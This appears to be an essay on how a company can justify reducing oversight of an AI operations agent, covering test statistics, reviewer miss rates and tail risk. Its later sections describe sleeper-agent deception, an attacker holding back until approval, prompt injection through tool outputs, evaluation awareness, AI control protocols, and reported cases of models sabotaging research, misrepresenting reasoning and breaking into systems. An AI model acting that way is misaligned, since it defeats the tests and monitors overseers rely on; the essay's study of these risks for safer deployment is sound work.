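Developers of self-driving cars began by putting a safety driver behind the wheel to take over when the software made a mistake. The safety driver creates the same selection problem as a reviewer, because nobody sees whether the car would have crashed without the takeover. Engineers can replay the moment in simulation to estimate what the car would have done, which corresponds to scoring an agent's proposal before review.

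Waymo (2023), Alphabet's robotaxi company, reported two collisions of the kind people report to the police in its first million miles without a safety driver. Two events in a million miles rule out a rate above about 6.3 per million. That is useful evidence about ordinary collisions but little evidence about serious ones. Waymo later estimated that its cars, driving 4 million miles a week, had 92% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, preventing one about every eight days. These figures imply that human drivers have about one serious-injury crash every 4 million miles. A million miles without one would rule out only rates above three per million, roughly 12 times the human rate.

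Waymo therefore could not have used its driverless record to justify removing the drivers, and needed other evidence first. It still describes its crash data as retrospective validation and judges its system's readiness by a separate safety methodology. In 2023, it also cited reconstructions of fatal crashes and tests of how well its system avoids collisions. For an agent, the equivalents would be replays of past incidents and tests on emergencies that are rare in normal use.

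Waymo's later record is strong. Its latest analysis covers more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas up to the end of June 2026. It found about 185 injury crashes, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,025 that human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. But analysts caution that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The record is therefore not evidence of how safely the cars would drive on unmapped country roads, just as the operations agent's restarts are not evidence of how safely it handles deletions.

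Comparing software with people can also help a company choose its tolerable failure rate. If engineers restart the wrong service 1% of the time, the company has a reason to accept 1% from the agent. In 2023, Waymo noted that the human figures need calibrating first, for example by counting only collisions that people would typically report. The work also has to be similar. If engineers handle the difficult restarts and leave the easy ones to the agent, comparing their failure rates will make the agent look more reliable than it is.

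### When a new version resets the record

A record covers only the version that produced it, so if the supplier replaces the model, the company should normally return every type of action to approval. A new tool or permission requires the same for the actions it affects. Rewriting the instructions may also require returning every type of action to approval, as the results of Wiedmann and colleagues suggest. Correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions probably requires only rerunning the standard tests.

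Full resets can prevent an agent from ever graduating to less supervision. An agent that makes 200 settings changes a month would take more than seven months to reach 1,497 approvals, even if reviewers rejected nothing. If its supplier changes the model every three months, engineers will have to approve the agent's settings changes indefinitely, unless the company can keep using a fixed version.

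Running the two versions side by side can shorten the process. For a month, the old version keeps working while the new one receives the same requests and only records what it would do. Suppose the new version's proposals match the old version's actions in 98% of the operations agent's 9,000 reversible actions. The new version is no worse than the old in those cases, so engineers need to examine only the other 180. If they would notice any harmful proposal and find none, they can rule out a harm rate above about 1.7% in cases where the versions differ. Those cases then add at most 0.03 percentage points to the old version's failure rate, or 0.08 if the engineers catch only 40% of harmful proposals.

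This comparison works for single actions. In a longer task, the new version may take a different first step and reach a situation the old version never faced, so the records can't be matched from that point on. The company still has to watch the new version do longer tasks, starting by requiring approval. Like the rest of the procedure, the comparison also assumes that an agent behaves the same way once it is trusted.

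## Judging the trade for rare and severe failures

A company can judge its testing and oversight by counting failed restarts and failed settings changes, because it expects to see several a month. But if it tolerates losing its live customer database only once in 1,000 years, it has to judge both without seeing the failures that matter most.

### How far direct testing can go

The target for critical systems in airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, show that this target is not excessive, because it still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure across a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years.

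In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long testers should expect to wait for a single failure. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, the expected wait is ten billion hours, or more than a million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, it is still 114 years.

Failure-free testing has the same limit. Littlewood and Strigini show that if testers start with no opinion about a program's reliability and it runs for some time without failing, it has an even chance of running that long again without failing. Testers would therefore need a billion hours of failure-free testing to have even odds that the program will run for another billion hours without failing.

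Fixing the faults that testing finds isn't enough, because testing tends to find the common ones first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, nearly twelve times as much testing improved reliability less than fourfold. A supplier's good record also adds little assurance. If its last ten products all met the target and the buyer started with no opinion of the supplier, the next one still has a 1 in 12 chance of missing it.

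Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied similar reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo's driverless cars had covered roughly the same distance by June 2026, but while carrying passengers, so the evidence came too late to inform the decision to deploy them.

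### When test runs are cheap

Software agents seem to escape this limit, because a company can run many copies faster than real time. In Butler and Finelli's analysis, a flight controller that handles ten inputs a second would need over a million years of testing, but a system that handles one input a day would need only 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second. They set slow systems aside because they were writing about real-time control. The operations agent takes about 14 actions an hour, so it is closer to the slow system.

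Suppose the company wants to show that fewer than one action in a million is harmful, which takes about 3 million clean runs. If each run takes a minute and 1,000 copies run at once, the testing takes 50 hours. The company also has to determine whether each run was clean, which Butler and Finelli warn often takes longer than the run itself. If an automatic grader wrongly flags 0.1% of clean runs, people would have to investigate 3,000 of them.

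When it is easy to run many trials, the main limit on testing is which situations the tests cover. If the tests leave out situations that make up 0.1% of the agent's work, and the agent fails in a tenth of those, it would fail once in 10,000 actions overall. That is 100 times the target rate, yet the agent could still pass every test.

Real records improve coverage but contain few rare events. Williams and colleagues, who forecast ChatGPT's behaviour from past conversations, point out that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million (the chance that it does is about 10%). They suggest sampling more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong, then correcting for the resulting bias. This would not reveal a danger from a new ability if the old conversations never call on that ability.

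### Forecasting rare behaviour from smaller samples

A tester can sometimes learn from near misses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each test query's "elicitation probability", which is how likely it is to produce a harmful answer, even if none appeared in the test. They can estimate this by repeating the query many times or, for a specific answer, calculate it directly from the model.

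They then study the riskiest queries. If q is the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds, they find that

−ln(−ln q) ≈ c + d × ln n

where c and d are constants. They fit this line to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend it to larger values of n. The table shows the pattern with invented figures.

| Rarity of the query | Chance of a harmful answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
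| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

A test of 1,000 queries would probably produce no harmful answers here. But the forecast is that a deployment with 100,000 queries will probably include a query with at least a 1 in 60 chance of producing a harmful answer, which is over 100 times the highest chance measured in the test.

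Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000 queries, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across their tests of this measure, 34% of the forecasts were too low. They also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions, though they caution that such answers may not match its behaviour in open-ended work.

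The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, but Jones and colleagues note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model. They checked the method only on deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models. They explain that this can happen when real use contains a rare kind of input that the test set lacks, because the forecast then reflects only the ordinary inputs. They propose training the model so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. This reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold in a game where a model had to protect a password. However, a customer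 who buys access to a finished model usually can't retrain it this way.

Small samples are another weakness. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) used a related method to measure how quickly toxic answers become rarer as toxicity reaches extreme levels. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to change this rate greatly. With 30,000 prompts, the effect was about 30 times smaller. A standard check of the pilot's statistical fit had not revealed the problem.

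The probabilities are becoming easier to measure. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, alter a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then weight each answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to give it. This method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly sampling the original model, and 500 samples can be enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000. But they found that a harmless rewording of a request can change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so the result for one wording may not apply to another. Schwarzer and Niekum add that deliberately causing severe failures can itself be dangerous when agents have real tools.

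Forecasts are therefore more useful for deciding to keep a safeguard than for deciding to remove one. If a safeguard stops nine in ten failures, the agent must fail a tenth as often before the safeguard can be removed without increasing failures. A forecast that is wrong by a factor of ten could suggest that much improvement when the agent hasn't improved at all.

### Why people miss rare failures

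If tests can't rule out rare failures, a company's reviewers may miss them too, because people are more likely to miss what they seldom see. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed about 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did.

In 10,000 images, the first group would see 5,000 targets and miss 350, while the second would see 100 and miss 30. Targets became 50 times rarer, but missed targets fell only about twelvefold. In the residual-risk equation, the miss rate m then depends on the failure rate p:

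R = N × p × m(p) × k

A power law fitted to Wolfe's two results makes m proportional to p^−0.37, so m rises as p falls. On that curve, a tenfold cut in p reduces missed failures only about fourfold, and halving p reduces them by 35% instead of 50%. The curve can't hold below about one failure in 2,500 actions, where m would reach 1.

The prevalence effect makes no difference to a company that removes its reviewers, because m is then 1 whatever p is. As failures become rarer, the company has less to lose by ending human review, but it also has less reason to rely on that review to catch the failures its tests missed.

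Much rarer targets seem to be even harder to find. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found only 27% of the items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, but 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time. Their success seemed to depend on how often each kind of item appeared. If the same is true of people reviewing agents, finding many wrong settings will not keep an engineer alert to a rare attempt to leak customer data.

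Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted breast scans with known results into a clinic's normal work, where about 1% of patients then had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers there and 12% of the same cancers in a test where cancer was common, according to the news summary *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no such effect, even among novices, perhaps because its task was fairly easy. All these studies involve images, and an engineer reading commands may behave differently.

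Many obvious remedies have failed, including delays before people can answer, displays shown in two halves, and eye tracking that tells people where they haven't looked (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*). Studies disagree about whether a second reader helps. If wandering attention is the main cause of misses, as the title of *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) suggests, shorter sessions might help.

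Becker and colleagues had more success with probes, which are extra cases with known targets. Adding 50 probes to 250 ordinary cases helped people find more of the real targets. The benefit came from making targets seem more common and depended on how often the probes contained the same kind of target. Seeded failures could help an agent's reviewers in the same way, but at that ratio the operations agent's engineer would have to review 2,000 extra actions each month, which would take about 33 hours. The company also couldn't seed a kind of failure that nobody had imagined, and the higher catch rate would last only while the frequent seeding continued.

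An automated monitor that judges each action separately doesn't have lapses of attention, but when failures are rare, the person who checks its alarms still can. If one action in a million is harmful and the monitor wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless actions, it raises about 4,000 false alarms for each harmful action, so the person checking them is again looking for something very rare.

### Combining two moderate claims

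A company can prove two moderate claims, one about the agent and one about its oversight, instead of one extreme claim about the agent. Suppose it wants fewer than one action in a million to be harmful and get past oversight. Without oversight, showing this takes about 3 million clean runs. If oversight stops nine in ten harmful actions, the agent's failure rate can be as high as one in 100,000, which takes about 300,000 clean runs to show.

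| Share of harmful actions stopped | Failure rate the agent must beat | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 99% | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

The saving requires oversight to catch nine in ten of the agent's real remaining failures. If it catches nine in ten seeded failures but only half of the real ones, it misses one failure in 200,000 actions, five times the target. Even if oversight catches nothing, the clean runs support a limit of one failure in 100,000 actions.

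Checking the 90% directly would eliminate the saving in test runs. The company would have to see oversight stop about 30 real failures in a row, and an agent that fails once in 100,000 runs would take about 3 million runs to produce them. In general, the check requires about 3/m failures, and each takes 1/p runs on average, so the total is about 3/(p × m), the same number of runs needed to test the agent and its oversight together.

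The company could instead seed 30 failures in an afternoon. This would avoid 2.7 million test runs, but the company would have to assume that its seeded failures are as easy to catch as the agent's rare ones. That assumption may be reasonable for a monitor that checks the actual effect of each command, but it is doubtful for an engineer, who would see a real failure from this agent only about once every ten months.

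Software engineers have met the same difficulty with backup programs. Butler and Finelli give an example in which separately written versions of a program each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, two would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a test lasting 100 years would probably still show no joint failures, and the testers might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

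Experiments give good reason to doubt that failures are independent. In one that Butler and Finelli describe, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than they would have if the versions failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so programmers who never communicate may still fail on the same ones. A beta-factor calculation can allow for such shared causes, but the company still needs a value for beta in the range where it has no data.

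Layering is still worthwhile because it can greatly reduce risk, even when nobody can prove by how much. The case for it is strongest when the added layer works very differently from the agent, as a fixed permission rule does. But the company should not treat 300,000 clean runs and a 90% catch rate as equivalent to 3 million clean runs unless it can defend the assumption behind that equivalence.

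### When one failure cannot be undone

Under an average exchange rate, many small losses count the same as one large loss with the same expected cost. This works if the company can survive every loss. Suppose it moves some reviewers from deletions to restarts. This halves the cost of outages but makes the company more likely to lose all its customers' data, which would cost $12 million.

| | Before | After |
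|---|---|---|
| Cost of outages per year | $120,000 | $60,000 |
| Chance per year of losing all customer data | 1% | 1.5% |
| Average total loss per year | $240,000 | $240,000 |
| Chance of losing the data within ten years | 9.6% | 14.0% |

The trade is neutral on average. But if a $12 million loss would bankrupt the company, it would not survive to recover the loss through later savings on outages. To avoid a cost it can measure, the company would also be accepting a risk whose probability it can barely estimate.

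Investors and insurers use measures that give more weight to bad outcomes. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) discusses conditional value-at-risk, the average loss in a chosen share of the worst cases. In the worst 5% of years, the company's average loss rises from about $2.5 million to $3.7 million, so this measure shows harm that the ordinary average doesn't show. But the measure is harder to estimate for smaller shares, because they contain fewer observations.

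The difference between average and worst losses may be growing. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) finds that incidents per unit of AI use seem to be falling while the largest losses seem to be rising. It contrasts a 2022 case in which Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy with a 2025 lawsuit alleging that false claims by Google's AI search cost a solar company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. If these trends continue, a few severe events could account for most of the expected loss, and a long record of small incidents would be little help in estimating the total.

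Limits on scale reduce the largest possible loss without requiring the company to know p. Suppose the company keeps 100 customers' data in separate databases. A rule lets the agent delete one database, then blocks further deletions until an engineer confirms that the first was correct. A fault that would have destroyed all 100 now destroys one, at a cost of perhaps $120,000. If the agent fails ten times as often as the company thought, the company will lose single databases more often, but it won't lose them all at once unless the rule or the engineer also fails.

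The limit has to apply to all copies of the agent combined. If 50 copies each have their own allowance, a single misleading document could cause each of them to delete a database on the same day. The limit also works only if the damage can be divided into small amounts. Leaking one master password can expose every customer, so a limit of one password would not protect them.

A company can also limit the number of risky actions it allows to what its evidence supports. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an agent with 300,000 clean runs has a 99% chance of completing about 3,000 more without a failure, provided that the tests represent its real work. That would cover three months of the operations agent's deletions and access grants. If all 3,000 go well, the record grows by only 1%, so the next allowance should be hardly any larger. Jones and colleagues suggest using their forecasts in a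 similar way, to estimate during deployment how much longer a system can run at low risk.

If even one failure would be intolerable, the remaining option is to limit the agent's authority. The company can keep the master password where the agent can't access it and have two people carry out the few tasks that need it. Those people can also make mistakes, but the company's protection against the agent no longer depends on estimating a failure rate it can't practically measure.

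## Judging the trade when an agent may behave differently under test

A company that relies on clean test runs assumes that its agent will behave the same way in use. Realistic scenarios and large samples make that assumption safer when failures are accidental. They may not help if the agent, or someone trying to manipulate it, waits to act until the company stops monitoring.

### Errors, manipulation and deception

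An ordinary error does not depend on whether the agent is being tested. If the operations agent confuses databases with similar names, it will do so as readily in a test that includes such names as on a live server. Better tests therefore give the company a better estimate of the failure rate p.

In outside manipulation, another person causes the harmful action, for example by hiding instructions in a support ticket. The attacker can wait until the company has finished testing. The agent may have no tendency to deceive.

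A deliberately deceptive model pursues something its developers did not intend and behaves well while it expects someone to check. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) showed that developers can train such a model on purpose and that the deception can survive later safety training. It is much less certain how likely a model is to become deceptive without anyone intending it.

| Cause of harm | Behaviour in tests | What a clean record shows |
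|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | The same as in use, if the tests are realistic | An upper limit on p |
| Outside manipulation | Depends on which attacks the testers try | Resistance to those attacks |
| Deliberate deception | May match a safe agent's | Possibly nothing about later behaviour |

A model can also change its behaviour under test without trying to mislead anyone. If it suspects a scenario is artificial, it may take more care because someone is grading it, or less because nothing real seems to be at stake. Anthropic told its models in test instructions that they were in a simulation, and in four cases the models broke into real systems. A test can therefore overstate or understate the failure rate.

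### Why a longer test may not help

Inderjeet Singh, of Fujitsu Research of Europe, turns the worry about hidden behaviour into a theorem in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*. The argument has five premises:

1. While testing lasts, an attacker can hold back so completely that the results look like those of a safe agent.
2. The company approves safe agents most of the time, since a test that no agent can pass is useless.
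3. The attacker can tell when the company has given its approval.
4. After approval, nobody inspects the agent's work in a way that could lead the company to withdraw it.
5. The attacker still has access to the agent and can make it fail more often.

If all five conditions hold, the attacker does nothing until approval and then attacks. Singh compares this to cars whose software kept emissions within limits in the laboratory but let them exceed those limits on the road. Singh's attacker can be an outsider, but the reasoning also applies to a model that holds back until approval on its own.

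A safe agent and a waiting attacker are equally likely to pass the test, so passing doesn't change what the company should believe. If it thought there was a 2% chance of a waiting attacker before the test, it should still think so afterwards, whether the test had 100 runs or a million. In Kaur's example of a useful attack campaign, by contrast, a safe agent was nine times as likely as an unsafe one to survive.

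Singh proves that, for any test meeting these conditions, some attacker can cause an expected number of extra failures of at least

H(v − p_clean)(1 − γ)

H is the number of tasks the agent performs without inspection after approval. The agent fails each task with probability v while the attack is active and p_clean when there is no attack. The company's procedure rejects a safe agent with probability at most γ.

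Suppose H is 1,000, v is 0.5, p_clean is 0.01 and γ is 0.05. The bound is 1,000 × 0.49 × 0.95, or about 465 extra failures. A safe agent would fail about 10 times over the same 1,000 tasks. The bound doesn't depend on the length of the test. A longer test can support a stricter claim about how the agent behaved during testing, but if it still approves 95% of safe agents, the bound remains about 465. Postponing the decision doesn't reduce the bound either.

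This is a worst case, so the company should weigh it by how likely it thinks such an attacker is. At a probability of 2%, the expected number of extra failures is about 9, roughly as many as a safe agent would cause by accident. At lower probabilities, ordinary errors are expected to cause more failures than the attacker, and the methods for estimating p from clean runs still cover most of the risk.

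The company can also lower the bound by changing its terms. Containment lowers v if it blocks the harmful action no matter who caused it. Cutting v from 0.5 to 0.02 reduces the bound from 465 to 9.5. Inspecting the agent again after 100 tasks instead of 1,000 lowers H and reduces the bound from 465 to about 47. Raising γ would also lower the bound, but only because the company would be rejecting more safe agents.

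### Experiments with an attacker who waits

Singh tested the idea on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for agents that use tools. In its banking tasks, an agent earned approval in all 48 separate assessments. From the end of each assessment, Singh ran the same four further tasks twice, once with an attack and once without. The attack put instructions into what a tool returned to the agent.

With the attack, the agent violated a security goal in 96 of 192 tasks. Without it, the agent committed no violations in 191 tasks, and one task timed out. Even if the timeout counts as a violation, the attack added 1.98 violations per four tasks, with a 95% interval from 1.67 to 2.29. Since each pair of runs shared the same history, the attack is the only plausible cause of the difference, and the assessments contained no sign of it.

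The 50% rate is not a good estimate of v for current agents because Singh's agent used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and fairly old model. In the prompt-injection competition run by Gray Swan AI and others, 8.5% of attempts succeeded against the most vulnerable model. If v is 8.5%, the bound in the worked example falls from 465 to about 71, which is still seven times the number of accidental failures.

The experimenter decided when those attacks began. A separate experiment tested whether a language model playing the attacker could work out from unreliable hints alone that the assessment had ended. On average, it put the chance that approval had happened at 7% during the assessment and 74% afterwards. When the hints were random, the figures were 14% and 49%. The informative hints also raised violations after approval from 1.41 to 2.07 per eight tasks, though this increase could be due to chance if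 the missing results all went the other way. A company should therefore not count on keeping the date of its approval secret.

### Approval that the company can withdraw

The easiest premise for a company to remove is that inspection ends with approval. Singh analyses a monitor that keeps checking results. Its score rises after each failure and falls after each clean task. The company permanently stops the agent if the score reaches 1/α, where α is the largest acceptable chance of stopping a safe agent by mistake during the period.

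In a trial, Singh compared 48 deployments of 24 tasks each with and without the monitor. The attacker knew the monitor's rule and could see its score. The monitor stopped 45 of the 48 deployments and cut violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per deployment. It raised no false alarms in another 48 deployments without an attacker.

The number of tasks that the agent carried out also fell, from 24 to 12.21. If it had still violated its goals in half of its tasks, there would have been 6.1 violations. So more than 70% of the improvement came from doing fewer tasks. The rest came from the violation rate per task falling from 50% to 31%.

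For longer periods, Singh proves a limit on the number of failures beyond what a reference failure rate p₀ would produce:

extra failures ≤ √(½H(ln(H/α) + ε)) + 1, where ε = (1 − p₀)/(4p₀)

The reference rate must be at least as high as the safe agent's true rate. In the table, both are 1%, α is 5%, and the other values are the same as before.

| Tasks after approval | Extra failures an attacker can cause without inspection | Most extra failures with the monitor |
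|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 465 | 133 |
| 100,000 | 46,550 | 1,402 |

With a hundred times as many tasks, the limit on extra failures under monitoring rises only about elevenfold. But 133 extra failures would be intolerable if each one lost a customer's data. The guarantee also requires that the monitor receives truthful results and that the company can stop the agent before the harm becomes permanent.

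Random sampling is a simpler way to keep inspection going. If reviewers check 10% of the operations agent's actions and catch 40% of the harmful ones they see, they find 4% of all its harmful actions. On average, the first one they find would be the agent's 25th harmful action. This assumes that the agent can't tell which actions reviewers will check, and that its harmful actions are no harder to recognise than others.

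The company couldn't shut down the agent at the first failure, because the same sample would also include nearly one honest mistake a month. Someone would have to investigate each failure and judge whether it looks like an accident.

### Evidence on evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be in a test rather than in real use. An outside attacker doesn't need it, because anyone can find out that a product is on the market. But a deceptive model needs some way to tell testing from real use, so the case for distrusting its test results depends partly on how well it can do this.

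*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) credits the term "evaluation awareness" to Needham and colleagues, who showed in 2025 that leading models can distinguish transcripts of tests from interactions that resemble real use. In December 2026, AISI published results from a pre-release test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of runs, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技.

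That figure measures how often the possibility of being tested came up in the model's reasoning. This could help the model distinguish tests from real work only if it came up much less often in real work. If it came up in 96% of tests, it would be a useful signal at a rate of 5% in real sessions but almost no help at 95%.

A model can also remark on being in a test without acting differently. Singh cites *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect on Behaviour* (Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, 2026) for this point.

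AISI's figure and this finding can both be right, because the figure concerns what a model considers and the finding concerns what it does. But even a limited effect may be too large for a company that wants to cut oversight. If awareness of being tested suppressed a harmful action in only one case in 200, an operations agent that failed in 0.2% of test cases would then fail in 0.7% of cases in use, and the company would see more than three times the damage it had planned for.

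*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess one leading model's alignment because the model so often said it might be in a test. Anthropic and AISI both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, the model behind most of the unsanctioned actions in AISI's cyber tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree on whether better training or awareness of the evaluation explains the improvement. A deployer can expect a lower p in use if training explains it, but should expect less improvement than the tests suggest, or none, if awareness does.

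### Tests built from real use

Testers can make it harder for a model to tell a test from real work. AISI built a test environment by adding more realistic surroundings to Anthropic's tool Petri. The environment simulates a coding agent inside an AI company. Models considered the possibility of a test much less often in this environment than in Petri's own.

AISI then took anonymous tasks from its staff's real use of Claude Code, summarised them and ran them through the test environment. This helps show what gives a test away. If models recognise a test even when the task is real, the problem is the environment, and improving the tasks won't help. If they recognise it only when the task is invented, the testers need better tasks.

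In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used the institute's methods to test four leading models as coding assistants in a simulated AI lab, and found no confirmed case of sabotage of safety research. In tests that included later models, AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview continued sabotage about twice as often as Opus 4.6 and was much more likely to misrepresent its own reasoning in its output. Opus 4.7 did not appear to do either. AISI cautions that evaluation awareness and the small number of scenarios limit its conclusions.

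A model may behave well in a test because it suspects it is being tested. If it misbehaves despite any such suspicion, testers have found a real problem. A bad result can therefore be stronger grounds for keeping oversight than a good result is for reducing it.

The company with the operations agent could build tests from its own logs of past requests, much as OpenAI did for its simulated coding sessions. But a deceptive model might misbehave only when it gets an unusual opportunity, such as access to a master password, and ordinary logs contain few of those. If testers add one, the scenario may look artificial again.

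### Evidence from inside the model

A model may suspect a test without writing that down, so researchers also look for signs in its internal activity. The LessWrong forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this for Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each transcript from an automated audit. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice the model made.

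| Model | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether these choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much. Without this, a reader of the results doesn't know how far to adjust them.

A cautious company could leave out the runs in which awareness of being tested affected a choice the agent made. If that happened in 43% of 1,000 clean runs, the other 570 would rule out failure rates above about 0.53%, compared with 0.3% for the full thousand. This adjustment is fair only if the 570 runs are like the rest and the readings catch every affected run. The runs may differ because the situations that look least like tests may also offer the least chance to do harm.

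Researchers can also try to remove the model's awareness that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes work by Hua and colleagues, who changed a model's internal activity so that it behaved more as it would in deployment. A company with access to a model's internals could run the same tests with and without the change. If harmful actions rose from 2 to 9 in 1,000 runs with the change, the company should plan on the higher rate, though the change might also have made the model worse at its work.

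Evidence from inside the agent can help when more test runs can't. Singh's theorem treats the agent as a black box and assumes that the evaluator sees the same thing whether the agent is deceptive or safe. An evaluator who can also examine internal activity might see a difference. Suppose, using invented figures, that an internal check flags 80% of deceptive agents and 5% of safe ones. If the company initially thought there was a 2% chance that its agent was deceptive, and the check didn't flag it, that estimate should fall to about 0.4%. In the worked example, the expected number of extra failures would drop from 9 to 2.

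Nobody knows the real figures, because researchers mostly have models they deliberately trained to deceive, and a model that became deceptive in some other way might look different inside. A customer who only rents access to a model can't run such a check and has to rely on the supplier. The check also gives no information about an outside attacker who hasn't acted yet.

### Oversight under the same suspicion

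A company that tests less and supervises more still depends on tests, because the miss rate m comes from them too. Seeded failures show how often reviewers catch actions that resemble accidents. An agent working against its reviewers would not choose its actions at random, so a 40% catch rate on seeded failures could be far too optimistic. If the reviewer is another language model, it may share the agent's faults, or treat a seeded failure as a test and check it more closely than usual.

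Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening in AISI's tests, some faster than expected. Monitoring is still useful against less deliberate failures. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists simple mistakes among the things overseers need to detect, and an agent that makes a mistake has no reason to hide it.

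AI control is a way of designing safeguards on the assumption that the model may be working against them. Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues set out the approach in *AI Control* (2024). One team designs the safeguards, and another plays a hostile model and tries to cause harm despite them. The designers then measure how often the attempts succeed and how much useful work the agent can still do. If the safeguards hold against determined attempts, the company doesn't have to settle whether the model is trustworthy.

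In the residual-risk equation, this means giving the agent no credit for a low p and measuring m and k against the hostile team's best attempts. The response to a caught action then matters a great deal. Suppose oversight misses 11% of attempts, containment fails on 20% of those it misses, and a hostile agent keeps trying. If the company blocks each attempt it catches and lets the agent carry on, 20 attempts have a 36% chance of doing damage at least once. If it shuts the agent down the first time it catches one, the chance of damage before then is

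mk / (mk + 1 − m) = 0.022 / 0.912 ≈ 2.4%

With an m of 0.5, it is about 17%. Both calculations assume the attempts are independent, but a hostile agent would try to make sure they aren't. The company should therefore use the miss rate against the hostile team, not the average for seeded failures.

Control replaces an assumption about the model's aims with the assumption that the hostile team is at least as good as the model at getting past the safeguards. If the model has abilities that the team doesn't know about, the test will be too easy.

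### METR's review of Anthropic's risk assessment

Anthropic used both kinds of argument when it assessed its own models. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the risk of catastrophic harm from models that pursue the wrong aims. It claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. If a model were misaligned in this way, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The case therefore relies more on the models being sound than on oversight catching one that isn't. Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

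Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from very low to low in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and attributed the change to the incidents in cybersecurity tests.

In October, METR published an outside opinion by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess is that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded. They base this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and give less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They consider the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and are not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

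Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as fairly lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part. METR says that its conclusions did not change during the process and that Anthropic removed nothing.

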